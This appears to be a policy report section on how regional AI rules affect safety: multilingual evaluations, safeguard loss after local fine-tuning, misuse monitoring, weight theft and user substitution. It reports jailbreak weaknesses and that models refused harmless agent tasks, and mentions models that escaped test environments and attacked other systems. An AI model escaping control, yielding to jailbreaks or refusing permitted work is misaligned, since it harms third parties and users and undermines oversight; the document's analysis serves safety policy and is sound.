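The US government also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply lithography machines, advanced memory, wafers and other materials that American companies need to build AI chips. Brookings thinks this mutual dependence should encourage restraint on all sides, but advises against using it as a threat because that would invite a confrontation.

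## What regional differences do to safety

The June 2026 order cut off every country at once. Most other measures so far have led to different filters, hosting or launch dates in different countries. These differences affect who tests a model, who notices misuse, how many copies a lab has to guard, and what people use when a service disappears.

### Testing in more than one language

When a lab sells one model everywhere, a single set of tests covers the version every customer gets. Those tests are less informative about a version made for one country, or about conversations in languages the testers never tried. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) point out in *Lost in Refusal* that companies adapting a model often recheck its safety only in English or in the languages they used to adapt it.

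Governments have tried to fill part of this gap. The international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, has published three joint exercises, beginning with a pilot in 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. That exercise tested chat models, and the third tested agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task.

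| | Chat exercise | Agent exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Models | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One larger closed model, one smaller open-weight model |
| Risks | Violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
| Size of the full test set | 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language and model |
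| Average share of safe results | 85% and 74% | About 46% and 23% |
| English compared with other languages | Usually ahead, by up to 10–15% | Ahead for one model only |
| Automatic judge disagreed with people | In up to 19% of cases, depending on language | In 15% to 41% of cases |

In the chat exercise, native speakers decided whether each answer was acceptable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The models commonly failed by opening with a warning and then giving the harmful help anyway. The automatic judge, itself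 a language model, often rated these answers acceptable.

The marking scheme partly explains why the agents' scores look alarming. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by not managing to use its tools. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found such failures in roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English. They also found that the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A lab that relies on automatic judges would therefore know least about its model's safety in these languages, which its staff are also least likely to read.

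Local reviewers notice problems that a translation hides. Canada's institute reported that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. But taking part in an exercise does not give an institute control over it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no record shows that it or Canada's institute ran a model. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to.

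Both exercises ran the same models in every language, so they can show that a model is less safe in Korean than in English, but not whether the version a company offers in South Korea is less safe than the one it offers in Canada. No published exercise seems to have made the second comparison.

Labs can reply that most gaps between languages were modest and that the tested models were well behind the frontier. In extra runs for the agent exercise, larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, so today's best models may do better in every language. This is plausible for languages with plenty of written text, but it does not address the safety of a version that a lab has changed for one country.

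### Safeguards after local tuning

Tuning a model for a country, as OpenAI reportedly planned to do for the UAE government, can weaken its safeguards even if nothing in the training material is harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) covers small open-weight models tuned in nine languages. After tuning, some models complied with more dangerous requests and others with fewer. In the worst case highlighted, a model tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many dangerous requests in Portuguese as before. Testing in English would have been misleading, because the same model generally became more cautious in English after tuning in other languages.

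Nikkumbh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Korean. After harmless tuning, the share of answers to dangerous requests that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The rise appeared even when the tuning used no Korean material. Three native speakers, who did not know which version had written each answer, confirmed the rise but put its size at about 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure.

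It is hard to predict in which languages a model will become less safe. In six languages not used for tuning, the model's refusals of dangerous requests fell on average, but they rose slightly in Arabic. Even researchers who study the problem sometimes test only in English, as in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which leaves other languages for future work.

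These studies covered models far smaller than ChatGPT, and nobody has published equivalent results for a frontier model tuned for a government. A frontier lab has more staff and safety data than a university team, and it can keep separate filters around a tuned model. Researchers have also found partial repairs. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts training methods that help a model retain what it learned earlier. Both repairs that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried reduced the rise in Korean, but the more effective one made the model refuse more harmless requests.

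The risk is therefore manageable if the lab looks for it. A UAE version would need full safety tests in both Arabic and English, since officials may write in either. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had run them unless the company or the government published the results.

### Misuse that crosses regions

A lab detects much of the misuse of its models by studying records of what customers asked. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions often become clear only when the lab looks at several interactions together. If an attacker has stolen logins from a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Seoul, one account might ask how a certain type of server works while the other asks for help with a script. Each request looks ordinary on its own, but a lab that connects the two may recognise an attack. It can't connect them if it has deleted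 the records or isn't allowed to read them.

Regional hosting outside the United States usually keeps API customers' prompts out of OpenAI's misuse logs, as already described. Those customers include banks and hospitals whose accounts would be useful to a thief. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the attempted misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring those customers' traffic.

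Anthropic and OpenAI first took opposite approaches to retaining customer data. From June 2026 Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, with no exemptions, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had promised to keep offering an option under which it retains nothing. Anthropic's rule was better for detecting misuse but difficult for businesses in regulated industries. It would also conflict with a localization law such as India's rule on payment data if Anthropic stored the records abroad.

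Both labs have since moved towards a compromise in which the customer holds the records and the lab's automated systems search them for signs of misuse.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the records stay | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's with the customer's key | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who sees an alert | The customer sees it in full, and OpenAI sees its type and severity | The customer |
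| Who reviews the content | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer's own staff, if it chooses |

This could satisfy many localization rules, since a German bank could keep its records in a German data centre. Its main weakness is that the customer investigates itself. That works against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. It is also unclear from either company's description how well its system would link the Frankfurt and Seoul accounts when different customers hold the records. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention until the new system was ready, which left a temporary gap in its monitoring.

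OpenAI can withdraw the no-retention option from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a customer that was responsible for the misuse.

Storing logs in a particular country doesn't alone stop a lab from reading them. Staff in San Francisco can search records in Frankfurt unless a law or contract forbids it. Monitoring is weaker when a rule or contract requires the lab to delete records or bars it from reading them. A government that wants to protect its citizens' data without helping attackers could therefore require local storage and still allow automated checks on the stored records.

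### Copies of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab cannot recall the copy. The lab has to put the weights in every data centre where the model runs, so each additional site gives thieves another target.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each site holding the weights has an independent 1% chance of theft each year. With n sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With one site in each of the three regions where OpenAI offers to run ChatGPT's models, the risk is about 3% a year. Adding one site in each of the seven regions where the company only stores data would raise the risk to about 9.6%.

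A rule that only requires customers' records to be stored locally does not increase this number, because a data centre that holds only those records needs no copy of the model. The added risk comes from requirements to run the model locally.

Labs can object that the risks of theft at different sites are not independent. A thief may find it easier to take over the account of a headquarters employee who can access the weights at any site, and adding a site in Abu Dhabi hardly changes that risk. Labs already run their models in many American data centres, so one more makes little difference if it is equally well guarded. Models also reach the UAE later, which limits the damage a theft there could do.

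How well each site is guarded therefore matters more than the number of sites. Under the same assumptions, one badly guarded site with a 5% yearly chance of theft adds about as much risk as five ordinary ones. A government that requires local processing has a strong reason to set security standards for the building, the staff and the network. For the same reason, regulators should be careful about holding weights themselves. If the European Commission used its power to demand a model's weights and stored them itself, it would create another site to guard.

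### What people use when a service disappears

A block may push people towards something less safe. The clearest evidence comes from Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) jumped on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three days, while use of the anonymity network Tor stayed higher. This pattern is consistent with people taking a few days to find a way round the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that searches for VPNs rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level once it ended.

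These users wanted the same product rather than a replacement. A person who reaches a chatbot through a foreign server gets the foreign version, without any protection the company added for their own country. Others could use another service. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, kept working in Italy throughout the ban, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

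None of these studies measured switching to open-weight models, which were much weaker in early 2023. There seem to be no public figures on what Indonesians used while Grok was offline, or on which models European developers chose after Meta excluded them from multimodal Llama.

The broadest usage data come from Microsoft (2026), which found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Its estimated market share was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, according to Euronews. American services face restrictions in these places, or people have limited access to foreign technology, so the figures are consistent with users turning to whatever remains available. But ClickOrlando (2026) notes that DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and that few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI at all. Microsoft also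 has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells OpenAI's models. Most DeepSeek users in these countries probably use the company's own app, which it can still filter, rather than a copy on their own computer.

Today an open-weight model is a far better substitute for a closed one than it was in 2023. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Their makers cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machine or stop its owner from removing the safeguards. In the international agent exercise, the open-weight model passed about half as often as the closed one, but it was smaller, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to openness.

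The risk that users will switch to less safe models is a weaker argument against blocks than it first appears. A student who loses ChatGPT for a month and runs an open model instead is unlikely to do anything dangerous with it. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download one whether or not a regulator has blocked a chatbot. The greater danger is to privacy and quality. A company that cannot get the product it wants may put customer data into a service with weaker privacy protections, or adapt an open model without checking whether its safeguards still work.

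### What several regulators can catch

The same arithmetic that counts against extra sites favours extra regulators. Suppose one regulator finds 40% of a model's serious flaws, again an invented figure. Three regulators with the same success rate and independent methods would together find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three used the same test, they would still find only 40%.

Regulators' cases have sometimes been independent in this sense, because each agency looked for what its own law covers. South Korea's privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts abroad without consent, which a safety test would not have detected. Communications regulators in Southeast Asia acted on Grok images that X's safeguards had missed. The joint exercises were less independent. Participants brought new languages and some new tasks but mostly relied on the lead institute's scoring tools, so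 a flaw in those tools could affect every country's results. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would make the results more independent but probably harder to compare.

A late launch can also help users, because they get a product that people elsewhere have already tested. Two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of biology questions the model handed to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Users in a country that received Fable 5 only in September would have avoided two months in which ordinary health questions often triggered the safeguards, which is a gain in convenience more than in safety.

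This benefit depends on why the product is late. The GDPR delays gave companies and regulators time to settle legal questions, but there is little sign that anyone used that time to look for dangerous behaviour. A late launch also weakens security when the product helps defenders, as it did during ENISA's wait for Mythos. A country that receives an older model instead of waiting for the new one may also get older safeguards.

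A rule that works in one market can spread to others. The EU's ban on nudification tools followed the Grok scandal, in which several governments showed within days that X could change its product. But a change can also stay regional. When X geoblocked some images, people in countries without a relevant law kept a function that the company had judged risky enough to remove elsewhere. Other governments can learn from regional rules what a company is able to do, but their users benefit only if those governments ask for the same change or the company extends it voluntarily.

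### Which harms a local rule can reach

Regional differences matter most for harms that occur when people use a product. A regulator can see an abusive image, a leaked conversation or a slanted answer, trace it to a service on its territory and ask for a change that takes days or weeks. Severe risks usually begin before people use the product or outside the regulator's territory.

| Harm | Where it starts | What a rule for local users can do |
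| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual images of real people | An answer to a user's request | Stop local users from making them, but not users abroad |
| Misuse of personal data | Training, or storage of conversations | Force notices, objections and limits on transfers |
| Unsafe answers after local tuning | The country's own version | Require tests in the languages that people use |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Any account, in any country | Make local accounts harder to misuse |
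| Theft of a model's weights | Any site that holds them | Set security standards for local sites |
| A model escaping from a test | Inside the lab | Almost nothing |

Regional rules give only partial protection, even against everyday harms. A scammer in another country can use a version of the model with weaker Japanese-language safeguards to write a scam message to a pensioner in Japan. Japan can tighten the rules for accounts on its territory, but the scammer's account is elsewhere. The pensioner is safer if the lab improves the model's Japanese-language safeguards in every country.

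Regional rules are even less able to address severe risks, because these come from what a model can do and how well the lab controls it. The models that broke out of test environments in July attacked other organisations' systems, and filters on the labs' products would not have helped. Few middle powers have rules that could apply to such incidents, and it is still disputed whether the EU's rules cover models used only inside a lab. Australia's planned standards could address these risks more directly, because they concern how the lab develops the model rather than what Australians may ask it.

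Some rules reduce one risk while increasing another. A country that requires a model to run locally protects its own citizens' conversations, but if someone steals the weights from the local site, people in any country could be harmed.
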